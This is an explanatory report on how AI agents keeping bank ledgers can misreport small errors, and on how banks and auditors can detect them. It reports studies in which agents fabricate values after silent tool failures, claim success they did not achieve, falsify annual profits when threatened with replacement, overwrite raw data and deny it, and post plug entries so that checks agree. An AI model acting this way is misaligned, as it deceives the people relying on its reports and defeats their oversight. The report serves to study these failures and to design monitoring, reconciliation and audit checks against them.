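Only four of the 22 incidents involved fabrications like this, and in one of the four, ordinary code caused the fabrication. When a call to a language model failed, a weekly review job sent out leftover headings as if they were the review and recorded that the model had worked. Many of the other incidents were more mundane. One job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule, and 67 automatic checks contained no working code, so they passed every time for months.

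The system had 4,286 software tests, yet a person reading the output caught about 70 percent of the silent failures. Wu, who owns the system, classified the incidents with the AI model that helped build it and had no independent reviewers. The sample also leaves out failures that the tests caught at once and failures that nobody has found yet, so the 70 percent figure applies to one attentive user, not to agents in general. That user noticed problems such as a digest that seemed shallow or a message that never arrived, but a reader would have no such clue from a 13-cent ledger entry.

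Agents can also fail to act on evidence of a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs in which teams of agents answered research questions or wrote programs. In 68 of them (72 percent), the record contained evidence of the error before the run ended. In 41 of those 68 runs, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in another 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. Together, these two groups make up 88 percent of the 68. In one case, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were simulated and still reported the gyms as verified.

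The 88 percent probably overstates how often agents ignore such evidence, because the sample contains only failures and so excludes runs in which an agent noticed a contradiction, fixed the error and finished the task. Claude, a language model, did all the annotation, and no person checked its labels. Some runs had an earlier human label for the original error, and Claude's label was within one step of it in 59 percent of them, though the two labels had slightly different definitions. None of the agents changed a shared or outside system such as a company's ledger.

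Wang and colleagues also found misreporting by the software surrounding the agents. In 25 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. A user would have had no reason to doubt where the answer came from.

### When a tool fails without saying so

A bank's agent depends on tools for balances, prices and exchange rates, and these tools sometimes return nothing usable. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested how models respond to such failures. They asked for a value that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance, and made the tool return an unusable result every time. They counted an answer as dishonest if the model gave a value that the result did not support, or gave an invented reason for not answering.

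| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| An error or a timeout | 0% |
| "OK", but cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| "OK", but no data | 8.1% |
| "OK", but without the field needed | 14.0% |
| "OK", with an outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| "OK", with a corrupted value | 23.3% |
| "OK", with the value redacted | 45.3% |

The model was reliably honest when the tool reported a failure, but much less so when it had to notice the problem itself. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Between 6 and 26 percent of runs with a tool fault ended in a confident fabrication, rising to 38 percent for faults that returned partial data. When access was denied outright, agents mostly reported the failure honestly.

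The highest figure in the table may not be the most worrying for a bank, because it includes cases where the model simply repeated the unusable content. Sethi and colleagues counted these as fabrications, but a manager who reads that a balance is "[REDACTED]" will know that something is wrong. An old bond price is harder to notice because it looks just like a current one. If an agent valued 1,000 bonds a day and 20 of the prices were out of date but marked "OK", it would present about four of those 20 as current at the benchmark's rate. This example is only an illustration, since the rate comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025.

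### Claims of success

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 simple tasks that the models could not complete as instructed. The instructions did not threaten the models or encourage them to lie. When the file reader was broken, the agents gave an answer without mentioning the problem in an average of 62.5 percent of tasks. When the file opened but did not contain the answer, the average was 76 percent.

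In another test, the requested file was unreadable, but a similarly named one was in the same folder. The agents used the second file without saying so in 54 percent of tasks. When asked to download a document that did not exist, they wrote a fake version and passed it off as real in 45 percent of tasks. GPT-5 never did this, which the researchers link to the anti-deception measures described in OpenAI's system card, the safety report a developer publishes with a model. But GPT-5 failed to mention the broken file reader in 62.5 percent of tasks.

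These results seem to conflict with the 0 percent that Sethi and colleagues found for announced errors, since Guo's broken tools also returned error messages. Part of the difference is probably because many of Guo's tasks required a fixed answer format, such as choosing one of several options, which left no obvious place to report a failure. When the researchers dropped that requirement, unreported failures fell from 87.5 to 47.5 percent for one DeepSeek model and from 95 to 72.5 percent for Kimi K2. A posting template with a field for the amount but none for problems could also make agents less likely to report failures.

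Guo and colleagues call this behaviour deception, but their definition requires only that the final report implies more success than the record supports. A confused agent could meet it without intending to deceive. In some logs, however, the agent wrote that it had found no value and then gave one anyway.

*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine mostly newer models on 1,532 pairs of tasks. The two versions in each pair had the same facts, files and tools. The neutral version gave routine instructions, while the other added an inducement, such as a threat of replacement, a reward, weak checking or a conflict between two goals. A language model judged the results, and its verdicts matched human reviewers' in 97 of 100 sampled cases.

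| Type of task | Deception, neutral version (average) | Lowest and highest model, neutral | Deception with an inducement (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting results | 9.8% | 2.2% and 23.8% | 51.3% |
| Coding | 9.7% | 1.6% and 22.2% | 37.3% |
| Long tasks in which facts change | 31.3% | 1.5% and 58.3% | 87.0% |

The neutral column is the better guide to routine work, and its rates vary widely between models. In the long tasks, agents had to revise earlier records as new facts arrived, much as an accountant does at month-end. GPT-5.6 Sol misreported in 1.5 percent of the neutral versions and Claude Opus 5 in 58.3 percent. A low neutral rate did not guarantee honesty under an inducement, as Grok 4.5's misreporting rate rose from 3.1 to 99.6 percent when one was present. Across finance and organisational management, the average rate with an inducement was 72.7 percent, more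 than 50 percentage points above the neutral rate.

### Threats of dismissal and falling revenue

Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Survive at All Costs*, put four models in charge of an invented company's annual accounts. For each year from 2020 to 2024, each model read the raw figures, calculated the profit and reported it to the board. The researchers told each model that the board would replace it after consecutive losses and that nobody monitored changes to the raw data.

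All 40 reports for the two profitable years were correct, but 31 of the 60 reports for the three loss-making years showed a false profit. False reports rose from 7 of 20 in the first loss-making year to 14 of 20 in the last. In examples from 2024, when the company lost $4.6 million, the models reported profits ranging from $11,000 to $1.4 million. The models also overwrote the raw data in 23 of the 60 cases. When the researchers asked about the changes, GLM-4.5 admitted them and the other three models denied them.

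The correct reports show that the models could do the arithmetic. But the threat applied in every year, so comparing profitable years with loss years cannot separate the effect of the threat from the effect of the loss. The loss years also always came last, and once a model had reported one false profit, an honest report the next year could have exposed it. With five runs per model, differences between the models mean little.

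Milder financial trouble had no such clear effect in a simulation of competing businesses. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,583 emails between agents that each ran a vending-machine business for a simulated year. The agents had instructions to run their businesses profitably but none about honesty. It classified 12.6 percent of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained false claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to fix prices.

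The odds of sending such an email were 0.85 times as high when an agent's revenue was falling, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.28 to 2.45. That interval includes a large reduction, no effect and more than a doubling, so the result does not contradict the one for the financial manager. The emails also went to competitors rather than to a board, and falling revenue is a weaker pressure than an explicit threat of replacement. Low stock appeared to raise the odds by a factor of 1.58, but the estimate was smaller and no longer statistically clear when other models did the classifying.

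The result most relevant to bookkeeping is that the agents made 137 false claims about payments, all of which they could have checked in a banking tool. In 73 percent of these cases, the agent had looked at the ledger within the previous simulated day. The visible summaries of the agents' reasoning rarely showed whether they were lying. Of 218 misaligned emails with such a summary, 33 showed clear intent, mostly to fix prices, and none of the false factual claims did. A supplier wrongly told that an invoice has been paid is still owed the money, whether or not the agent was lying.

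### From large falsehoods to small deviations

None of these experiments measured an agent that was slightly wrong in the same direction day after day, so applying their results to such an agent requires some care. Guo and colleagues broke something in every task, so their 62.5 percent is a share of failures, not of all tasks. If a bank's file reader failed once in 1,000 tasks and the agent left 62.5 percent of those failures unreported, the bank would have about six unreported failures per 10,000 tasks.

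The experiments also score falsehoods that are easy to recognise. A judge can compare a reported profit with a $4.6 million loss, or a claimed download with an error message. Nothing in an agent's report would prompt the judge to look for truncated interest, so a low deception score gives little evidence about truncation.

Truncation also differs from most of these tests in that no obstacle stands between the agent and its goal. An agent that calls the wrong rounding function has nothing to hide, and these studies contain no evidence that agents deliberately shave small amounts from thousands of entries.

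The evidence is stronger for shortcuts. Using an old price to meet a deadline, or posting a plug entry, is much like switching to a similarly named file without saying so, which agents did in about half of the relevant tasks without any pressure. Some shortcuts would also bias results in one direction. Every false report in the financial manager's accounts turned a loss into a profit. An agent trying to please a trading desk might similarly pick the higher of two defensible prices each time, though this has not been tested.

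It is unclear whether agents would be more or less open about small departures than about large ones. An agent has little to lose by admitting a small departure, but it is also less likely to see it as wrongdoing. Xu and colleagues have some evidence on the second point. They gave Claude Opus 5 tasks with one incentive to deceive, then added pressure, a conflict of goals and weak checking in turn. Deception fell from 58.7 to 19.3 percent, while explicit refusals rose from 24.2 to 57 percent. The researchers suggest that heavy pressure made the manipulation obvious, while a mild incentive inside an ordinary task did not. If so, dramatic experiments could understate the risk in everyday work, but this experiment tested only one model and added the inducements in a fixed order.

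### Getting agents to admit errors

Instructions help to some extent. When Guo and colleagues told three models not to guess and to report anomalies, concealment fell from 64–83 percent to 25–50 percent. A more specific request worked better when Sethi and colleagues required the model to state whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before it answered. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1 to 0.9 percent (from 97 to 6 of 688). The statement was accurate more than 99 percent of the time, so simple software could read it and alert a person. This method is well suited to old prices and missing values, but it would miss a truncated amount because the retrieval worked and the agent would correctly write "OK".

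Developers can also train models to admit errors and hidden goals. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether the answer was right. They then gave it longer tasks with a second goal, such as booking flights only on one expensive airline, and told it to keep that goal secret. Before the training, it always denied having such a goal. Afterwards, questioning it identified the secret goals almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

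After training, the model still pursued its secret goals about as often as before, and it disclosed them only when asked. Its instructions also stated the goal, so it had something specific to disclose, whereas an agent that has misread the rounding policy has not detected any error to report.

OpenAI has trained models to follow the main answer with a confession, a second output in which the model lists what it was supposed to do and says whether it complied. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and an admission does not reduce the reward for the main answer. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model had to write sentences of exact lengths. The model learned to fool a weak judge by labelling sentences "(12)" whatever their real length, but its confessions became more accurate during training, until they were right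 nearly 100 percent of the time. However, models were more likely to leave a violation out of the confession when they had broken the instruction out of confusion than when they had done so intentionally. Confusion is probably the more common cause of small errors in a ledger. Adding the ledger's rounding policy to the list of things to check should help, since the model would then have to compare its entries with the policy.

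Rewarding an agent for giving up when it is stuck can teach it to give up every time. According to *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), this can happen under a simple scheme that ranks success above giving up and giving up above failure. The paper's training method avoided this problem in navigation, mathematics and the game Minesweeper, where models learned to give up selectively while still performing well.

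How often a model admits failure can also change when a developer retrains it for another purpose. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model 20 times with the same method to solve arithmetic puzzles. The training rewarded correct solutions and ignored whether the model admitted its failures. The resulting models solved between 34 and 49 percent of the puzzles, but they admitted anywhere from 26 to 90 percent of their failures.

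Rounding errors alone could produce much of this spread. In one test, the researchers changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which would make no difference in exact arithmetic, and admission rates still ranged from 19 to 85 percent. Penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed attempts roughly halved the variation between the 20 runs, but the model solved fewer puzzles. In a larger model, the same penalty cut false claims of success from 27 to 14 percent of failures and silent failures from 21 to 2 percent.

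These were small models on artificial tasks, and some other model families varied much less. Still, a bank that checks only whether an updated agent does the accounting as well as the old one could miss a large change in how often it reports its mistakes. The bank can test for this by giving the new version tasks it cannot complete and counting how often it reports that it couldn't complete them.

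## Which checks can catch a small bias, and how much data do they need?

Even an honest agent cannot report an error it has not noticed, so the bank needs checks that do not rely on the agent. If a program can calculate the correct figure, one wrong posting is enough to reveal the problem. The bank may need hundreds of thousands of trades to tell a small bias from chance when nobody knows the exact figure, such as the price a trade should have achieved.

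### Recomputing the answer

Exact recomputation repeats a calculation with fixed, separately written code and checks that the results match to the last digit. In the deposit example, the code gets 14 cents where the agent posted 13, so the check fails on the first account. A computer can repeat a million such calculations in seconds, so the bank can check all of them instead of a sample.

Most of the work is in keeping the second program up to date. It has to account for every rate change, leap year and promotional account, and when one is missing, staff get a batch of false alarms. Ignoring differences of a cent or less would prevent many of these alarms, but it would also hide truncation errors.

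The second program must also be independent of the agent, both in its code and in the balances it reads, and even then it cannot find a bill that nobody entered. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB (the US board that oversees auditors), separates problems like these from the risk of drawing an unrepresentative sample. The PCAOB warns that an auditor may apply a procedure to every transaction and still miss a material misstatement, for instance because the procedure does not suit the purpose.

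Recomputation also helps little with decisions that need judgement, such as whether a $900 bill is for a repair or new equipment. Wang and colleagues considered which controls could have reached the original error in each of their 95 failed agent runs. Tests against known answers could have reached it in 21 percent of the runs and human review in 33 percent. An independent judge that read the evidence the agents had ignored could have reached it in 74 percent. These figures are Claude's opinions based on the logs, since the researchers did not rerun any task with the controls in place, and none of the tasks was financial.

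### When nobody knows the exact answer

Suppose an agent buys shares for a bank in orders of $1 million. The bank compares the price it pays with the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices when the order arrived. The market moves while the agent works on the order, so the price paid typically differs from the midpoint by 20 basis points, or $2,000, in either direction. If the agent also overpays by 0.1 basis points, or $10, on every order, no single trade could reveal it.

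Averaging reduces the noise. For n independent trades, the standard deviation of the total error grows with √n, so the standard deviation of the average is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation for one trade. After 10,000 trades, the average has a standard deviation of 0.2 basis points, still twice the bias.

To find out how many trades are enough, the bank has to choose two error rates. The first is the chance of a false alarm, in which an unbiased agent fails the test. If the bank accepts a 5 percent chance, it should raise an alarm when the average is more than 1.645 of its standard deviations above zero, because a normally distributed average with a true mean of zero exceeds that level 5 percent of the time. If z1 stands for this number, the alarm line is at z1 × s/√n.

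The second choice is the power of the test, which is the chance of catching a bias that really exists. With a bias of d, the average is centred on d instead of zero. For the average to exceed the alarm line 90 percent of the time, d must be 1.282 standard deviations above the line. Call this number z2. Then d = (z1 + z2) × s/√n, and solving for n gives

n = ((z1 + z2) × s / d)²

With s = 20 and d = 0.1, the result is (2.927 × 200)², or about 343,000 trades. At $10 a trade, the bank has lost about $3.4 million by then. *Calculation of sample sizes with normal distribution as a model*, a formula sheet from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, gives the formula for detecting a bias in either direction. It splits the 5 percent between the two sides, which raises z1 to 1.960 and the sample to about 420,000 trades.

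| Bias (basis points) | Cost per $1 million trade | Trades needed | Loss by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1,000 | 35 | $35,000 |
| 1 | $100 | about 3,430 | $343,000 |
| 0.1 | $10 | about 343,000 | $3.4 million |
| 0.01 | $1 | about 34 million | $34 million |

A bias one tenth as large takes a hundred times as many trades to detect, so the bank loses ten times as much before it finds out, though much more slowly. At 10,000 trades a day, the test would catch a bias of 0.1 basis points in about seven weeks of trading and a bias of 0.01 basis points in nearly 14 years. The agent's underlying model would probably change many times in those 14 years, and each new version could have a different bias.

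The figure of 343,000 trades rests on two optimistic assumptions. The first is that the bank knows what an unbiased agent would pay on average. If it has to estimate this by comparing the agent with a human trader, both averages are noisy, and it needs about 685,000 trades from each. The second is that trades are independent, although orders on the same day face the same market. With 1,000 trades a day and a correlation of only 0.01 between any two of them, the formula for correlated errors multiplies the variance by 11. The bank would then need almost 3.8 million trades, even if it knew the unbiased average.

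Reducing the noise helps more than waiting, because halving s cuts the required sample to a quarter. The bank could compare each purchase with the midpoint at the time of purchase instead of when the order arrived. If that reduced the noise from 20 basis points to 2, about 3,430 trades would be enough, at a cost of $34,000. However, this benchmark would hide the cost of trading too slowly, because the midpoint also rises if the agent waits while the price rises.

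### A running total with an alarm

A bank that monitors an agent continuously cannot just repeat the same test every day. Over 20 independent tests, each with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, an unbiased agent has a 64 percent chance of failing at least one.

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, avoids this problem by keeping one running total. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954, and the international standard ISO's *Control charts* (2021) describes how to set it up for quality control. For the share purchases, it works like this:

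1. Start the total at zero.
2. After each trade, take the amount by which the agent overpaid (a negative number if it paid less than the midpoint) and subtract an allowance, k. The best choice for k is half the bias that the bank wants to detect, which here is $5.
3. Add the result to the total. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise an alarm if the total exceeds a fixed level, h.

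After each trade, the new total is max(0, old total + x − k), where x is the overpayment on that trade and k is the $5 allowance. If the agent is unbiased, the allowance lowers the total by an average of $5 a trade, so it tends to stay near zero. If the agent overpays by an average of $10, the total rises by an average of $5 a trade until it reaches the alarm level.

The university course *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) illustrates this with simulated samples of five measurements each. After the tenth sample, the average shifts by a fifth of a standard deviation. A traditional control chart, which judges each sample alone, raises no alarm. The CUSUM is 1.57 just before the shift, then rises to 3.40, 4.14 and 6.79, crossing its alarm level of 5.597 on the third sample after the shift. Such quick detection was lucky, since an approximation from the same course implies an average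 delay of about 22 samples.

The choice of alarm level is a compromise between delay and false alarms. Applied to the bank's trades, the approximation gives these results:

| Alarm level | Trades between false alarms (average) | Trades before it catches the bias (average) | Average loss by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | 100,000 | 43,000 | $430,000 |
| $1.1 million | 1 million | 148,000 | $1.5 million |
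| $1.9 million | 10 million | 311,000 | $3.1 million |

At 10,000 trades a day, the lowest level would produce a false alarm about every two weeks of trading, and staff might soon stop taking the alarms seriously. The highest would produce one about every four years. Moving from the middle level to the highest makes false alarms ten times rarer but only about doubles the delay.

Suppose the bank runs the fixed test on consecutive blocks of 343,000 trades. An unbiased agent then causes a false alarm every 6.9 million trades on average, and the test takes about 381,000 trades to catch a bias that starts with a new block. A CUSUM with the same false-alarm rate takes about 282,000.

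Among all tests with the same average time between false alarms, the CUSUM has the shortest average delay in the worst case, as *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) explains. Gary Lorden proved an approximate version of this result in 1971, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work. The result applies when the bank knows how large the bias will be. If the bank tunes the test for a bias of $10 a trade and the true figure is $4, less than the allowance, the test takes about 380,000 trades on average to raise an alarm at the middle alarm level.

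Some features of real market data can also cause false alarms. In one of Bourazas' examples, an alarm level meant to give a false alarm every 200 observations gave one every 38 when each observation resembled the one before. In another, doubling the noise without adding any bias cut the interval from 200 to about 15, so a volatile week alone could set off the alarm. A bank can correct for both by modelling how each observation depends on the one before and dividing each result by the current volatility. But it should not use the agent's own past average as the normal level, because if the agent has overpaid by $10 since its first day, the test would treat that overpayment as normal.

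An alarm also gives a clue to the cause. Bourazas notes that the change probably began just after the running total last stood at zero. If an engineer updated the agent's instructions around then, the bank can check that update first. With such a small bias, though, the date will be rough, because the total can leave zero by chance well before or after the real change.

### Sampling by the dollar

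Auditors often have to check balances that no program can recompute, because the evidence is in contracts, deliveries or letters from customers. Reading every document would take too long, so they check a sample. In monetary unit sampling, they select individual dollars rather than documents, and each dollar in the balance is equally likely to be selected.

Suppose customers owe a company $100 million according to its books, and the auditor will tolerate a total misstatement of $1 million. To draw a sample of 300, the auditor lines up all the invoices, picks a random starting point in the first $333,333 and selects every 333,333rd dollar from there. Each invoice that contains a selected dollar goes into the sample. An invoice for $333,333 or more is certain to be included, while one for $3,333 has a 1 percent chance.

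The number 300 comes from the chance that a sample contains no fictitious dollars. If $1 million of the balance is fictitious, each selected dollar has a 99 percent chance of being genuine. The chance that all 300 are genuine is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 percent, so the auditor has a just over 95 percent chance of finding at least one fictitious dollar. The sample size depends on the ratio of tolerable misstatement to the balance, so a $10 billion balance with $100 million of tolerable misstatement would also need 300 items.

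Smaller samples are much more likely to miss errors. The National Academies' *Bibliography of Statistical Practice in Auditing* summarises a 1982 study by Duke, Neter and Leitch, who found that decisions based on 100 observations tend to carry a high risk. In this example, a sample of 100 items would miss the fictitious $1 million 37 percent of the time.

Suppose an agent has entered some invoices twice, so that 0.5 percent of the dollars, or $500,000, are false. A sample of 300 items has a 78 percent chance of including at least one false entry. To reach 95 percent, the auditor would need about 600 items, or about 3,000 if the errors made up 0.1 percent of the dollars.

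If the agent instead overstates every invoice by 0.2 percent, all 300 items in the sample are wrong. An auditor who compares the exact amounts will see the error in the first invoice, but one who ignores differences of a dollar or two may accept a $500 invoice recorded as $501, along with every other invoice of about that size.

Auditors can detect a small bias and still project a total misstatement well below the tolerable amount. They project errors from the sample to the whole balance using each item's misstatement as a percentage of its recorded amount, which HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling tutorial*, a software vendor's guide, calls tainting. Here every item has a tainting of 0.2 percent, so auditors would correctly project a misstatement of 0.2 percent of $100 million, or $200,000, which is only a fifth of the tolerable amount. By contrast, a single fictitious invoice in the sample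 has a tainting of 100 percent and adds $333,333 to the projection.

The auditor also has to allow for errors that the sample may have missed. With the Stringer bound, a widely used and rather cautious formula, the upper limit for the 0.2 percent bias is about $1.2 million, which exceeds the tolerable amount. Nearly $1 million of that would apply even if the sample contained no errors. The auditor would probably do more work, but the formula gives no extra weight to errors that all go in the same direction, as these 300 do. A person looking at the list would notice the pattern immediately and could ask the company to recalculate every invoice.

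Sampling from recorded dollars is a poor way to find missing or understated amounts. An invoice that the agent never entered cannot be selected, and an understated invoice is less likely to be selected than if it were recorded at its full amount. To find omissions, the auditor has to start from records outside the ledger, such as delivery notes, and check whether each delivery has a recorded invoice.

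### Limits on the total

A bank can also set limits on the total of small differences. None of the studies described so far tested such limits on agents that keep ledgers, so the case for these limits rests mainly on arithmetic.

The simplest check is a control total, a figure that the bank calculates separately and compares with the sum of the agent's postings. The US Government Accountability Office's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), written for audits of federal agencies, gives the example of predicting interest expense from the debt and the interest rate. Suppose a million daily postings should average 14 cents each, or $140,000 in total. An agent that always truncates fractions of a cent would post about $5,000 too little, or 3.6 percent. A prediction based on exact balances would reveal the gap on the first day, but one based on a rough monthly average might itself be off by more than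 3.6 percent. According to the manual, more detailed data makes predictions more precise, so the bank could calculate a separate total for each type of account.

GAO considers the internal data behind a prediction more reliable if they come from outside the accounting function and accounting staff cannot manipulate them. It would make sense for a bank that uses agents to apply the same rule to them and prevent them from editing the balances or rates used in the prediction. Control totals take little effort to run, but they miss errors that offset each other, such as one customer's interest going to another.

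A separate account for rounding differences makes the lost fractions visible. For each posting, the system records the exact amount minus the posted amount, and it raises an alarm if the running balance reaches a limit. If the agent rounds correctly, a year of 250 million postings typically leaves a balance of about $46, so a limit of $200 would almost never cause a false alarm. An agent that always truncates would reach the limit after 40,000 postings, in about an hour. An agent that truncates one posting in 100 would reach it on the fourth day.

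Ordinary ledgers hold whole cents, so the bank needs somewhere else to store fractions of a cent. More importantly, fixed code must calculate the differences. If the agent does it and treats 13 cents as the exact answer, it will record a difference of zero. Unrelated differences could also end up in the account meant for these fractions, so the system should reject any single entry of a cent or more.

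When staff find and correct errors by hand, it helps to log the direction of each error as well as its size. An average error of $3, ignoring the sign, looks the same whether the errors cancel or add up. Recording the direction takes a little extra clerical work, but then even a simple count can point to a bias. If 65 of 100 errors favour the bank, the chance of a split at least that uneven, in either direction, is only about 0.4 percent when both directions are equally likely. But the log contains only the errors somebody found. Customers are more likely to complain about receiving too little interest than too much, so a log based on complaints could show a bias that doesn't exist.

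Monthly reconciliations usually allow a small unexplained difference, and many apply this tolerance to each month separately. Suppose the tolerance is $10,000 and a bank's agent loses $9,000 a month. Every reconciliation passes, and the bank loses $108,000 in a year. If the tolerance applies to the total since a difference was last explained, the second reconciliation fails because the total has reached $18,000.

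A tolerance that never resets can cause false alarms, because random differences also accumulate. If they average zero with a standard deviation of $3,000 a month, the total has about a one in three chance of being outside the $10,000 limit after a year. Staff would spend days looking for a cause that does not exist. The bank could widen the limit with the square root of the number of months, or use a CUSUM, which returns to zero only when the evidence for a bias disappears. Either would be better than resetting the total every month.

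The bank can test these checks by planting errors and counting how many the checks catch. If they catch all of 59 planted errors, the bank can be 95 percent confident that they would catch at least 95 percent of similar ones. The counts can also give a rough estimate of how many real errors the checks missed. If the checks catch 40 of 50 planted errors and 80 real ones, there were probably about 100 real errors, so about 20 are still in the books.

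That estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Staff tend to plant mistakes they can imagine, such as a wrong digit or a duplicate payment, so staff who had never thought of truncation would not plant truncation errors. Planted errors can also do harm if somebody forgets to remove them, so it is safer to plant them in a copy of the ledger. However, a test on a copy cannot show whether staff respond to alarms in their daily work.

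Changes to risk code and model parameters need a different check. Before approving a change, the reviewer should see the old and new results on the same data. This comparison would immediately reveal the switch from 252 trading days to 260.

Comparing each version only with the previous one can let a bias build up. If an agent makes ten changes and each lowers the measured risk by 0.4 percent, a reviewer who accepts any change under 0.5 percent will approve them all, and the measured risk will end up 3.9 percent lower. The bank can prevent this by also comparing each new version with a fixed older one. This extra comparison takes computing time and reviewer attention, and it slows down legitimate changes. It also cannot detect an error already in the older version, or one that appears only in market conditions absent from the test data.

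### Checks that a plug entry can satisfy

Many of these controls test whether two numbers agree, and an agent that can post entries may be able to make them agree. If the ledger is $5,000 short of the control total, a $5,000 plug entry closes the gap. A plug can also bring the rounding account back under its limit or return a cumulative difference to zero. The models in AccountingBench used plugs to make numbers agree, and the ledger feedback that Tumpati and colleagues tested also pushed models towards doing this.

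One defence is to require an agent to submit its figures before it sees the control total, much as shops sometimes ask a cashier to count the till without knowing what the system expects. If the figures differ, the bank can tell the agent so without revealing the size of the gap. This makes a plug harder to construct, but it also slows honest corrections, since the size of a gap is often the best clue to its cause. For example, a difference of exactly $1,821.54 may lead straight to a missing exchange loss.

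Restricting what the agent can post is more reliable. The ledger software can reject any entry that does not refer to a source document, and a second program can confirm that the document exists, that the amount matches and that no earlier entry has used it. These checks would stop invented transactions and most attempts to reuse old ones. An agent could still cite a real, unrelated bill for the right amount, so somebody has to read a sample of the documents. Month-end estimates, such as a provision for bonuses, often have no outside document, so the bank can require a person to approve them, which is practical if there are only a few dozen.

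The bank should also count write-offs and manual adjustments in the cumulative difference instead of letting them clear it. The total would then still move towards its limit if an agent posted $4.17 to miscellaneous expense every day.

When the total reaches the limit, the alarm should go to a person as well as the agent. In 34 of Wang and colleagues' 95 failed runs, something responded to signs of trouble, usually by trying again or changing the plan. None of these responses completely removed the original error, and only four removed part of it.

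## What does a financial audit do with errors too small to matter one by one?

Public companies and most banks hire an outside auditor to examine their accounts each year. The auditor gives reasonable assurance, meaning a high but not absolute level of confidence, that the financial statements contain no material misstatement. A misstatement is a difference between what the statements report and what the accounting rules require. It is material if it would probably change a reasonable reader's judgement. Auditors still care about small errors, because several of them may be material together, and a single error may become material as it builds up over several years.

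### How auditors set materiality

Auditors choose a materiality level in dollars when they plan the audit. For a profitable company, a common starting point is 5 percent of pre-tax profit. They plan their tests around a lower threshold, which international standards call performance materiality, to allow for errors that the tests miss. They need not record errors below a third, still lower threshold, called the clearly trivial amount.

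Suppose a bank earns $100 million before tax. The percentages below are common in practice, but no standard fixes them.

| Threshold | How the auditor sets it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Materiality | 5% of pre-tax profit | $5 million |
| Working threshold | 70% of materiality | $3.5 million |
| Clearly trivial | 5% of materiality | $250,000 |

An agent that truncated 250 million interest postings a year would overstate this bank's annual profit by $1.25 million. That is five times the clearly trivial amount, so an auditor who learned of the error would have to record it. But it is far below the working threshold, so the auditor's tests might miss it. If the agent truncated only one posting in 100, the yearly error would be $12,500, which is trivial by this measure.

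### Collecting the small errors

For US public companies, the PCAOB's *AS 2810*, a standard on evaluating audit results, requires auditors to collect every misstatement they identify unless it is clearly trivial, which is a much stricter test than being immaterial. To be clearly trivial, a misstatement must be inconsequential both alone and together with others, whether judged by its size, its nature or the circumstances. If there is any doubt, the auditor cannot treat it as clearly trivial. An auditor who finds one posting half a cent short therefore cannot dismiss it just because the amount is small, at least when the same process makes a million postings a day.

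Auditors must also record their best estimate of the total misstatement in the accounts they tested, not only the errors they found. If they check 300 truncated postings and find $1.50 of missing interest, they should project that error to all 250 million postings and record $1.25 million. The PCAOB also tells auditors not to assume that an error is isolated. That is good advice for any automated process, since the same code or instructions probably produced many other postings.

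A bias can go unnoticed if each error it causes is below the clearly trivial amount. With the thresholds above, 20 faults of just under $250,000 each would add up to about $5 million if they all raised profit. If each were equally likely to raise or lower profit, it would typically take about 400 for the net total to reach that level. Auditors are supposed to set the amount low enough that errors below it could not be material even when combined. This is a reason to set a lower amount for a bank whose agents tend to err in one direction, but the auditor would first have to suspect the tendency.

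The auditor must also allow for undetected errors. If the bank has left $4.2 million of known misstatements uncorrected, only $800,000 remains for everything the auditor has missed. When the total of known misstatements gets this close to materiality, the auditor must either do more testing or make sure management corrects enough of the errors.

The international standard, ISA 450, has the same exception for clearly trivial amounts and also requires auditors to reconsider their plan as the total approaches materiality. It goes slightly further on correction, since auditors must ask management to correct the misstatements they have collected, while the PCAOB requires auditors to report them in time for management to do so.

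### When every estimate leans the same way

Many figures in a bank's accounts are estimates, such as future loan losses or the value of a bond that rarely trades. If an estimate is reasonable and follows the accounting rules, the auditor usually does not treat it as a misstatement, even if the evidence best supports a different figure.

Suppose the bank has ten such estimates, and each puts profit $400,000 higher than the best-supported figure would. The auditor records no misstatement for any of them, but together they raise profit by $4 million. Under AS 2810, the auditor must consider whether this pattern indicates bias by management. If it does, the auditor must judge the effect of the bias together with the uncorrected misstatements. With the $1.25 million of truncated interest, the total is $5.25 million, which is above the bank's materiality level.

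This is the audit rule that comes closest to addressing a small bias repeated many times. A similar check on whether valuations leaned one way would probably have exposed the favourable ones that JPMorgan's controller accepted one by one.

The rule was written for managers, but an agent could produce the same pattern without any manager wanting it, for instance by always choosing the higher of two defensible prices. The PCAOB also tells auditors to look for estimates that sit at one end of the reasonable range one year and at the other end the next, because a company may be using the swing to smooth its profit. A bank could cause such a swing by accident if it replaced the agent's model with a version whose estimates tended toward the other end of the range. To distinguish this accident from deliberate smoothing, the auditor would at least need to know when the model changed.

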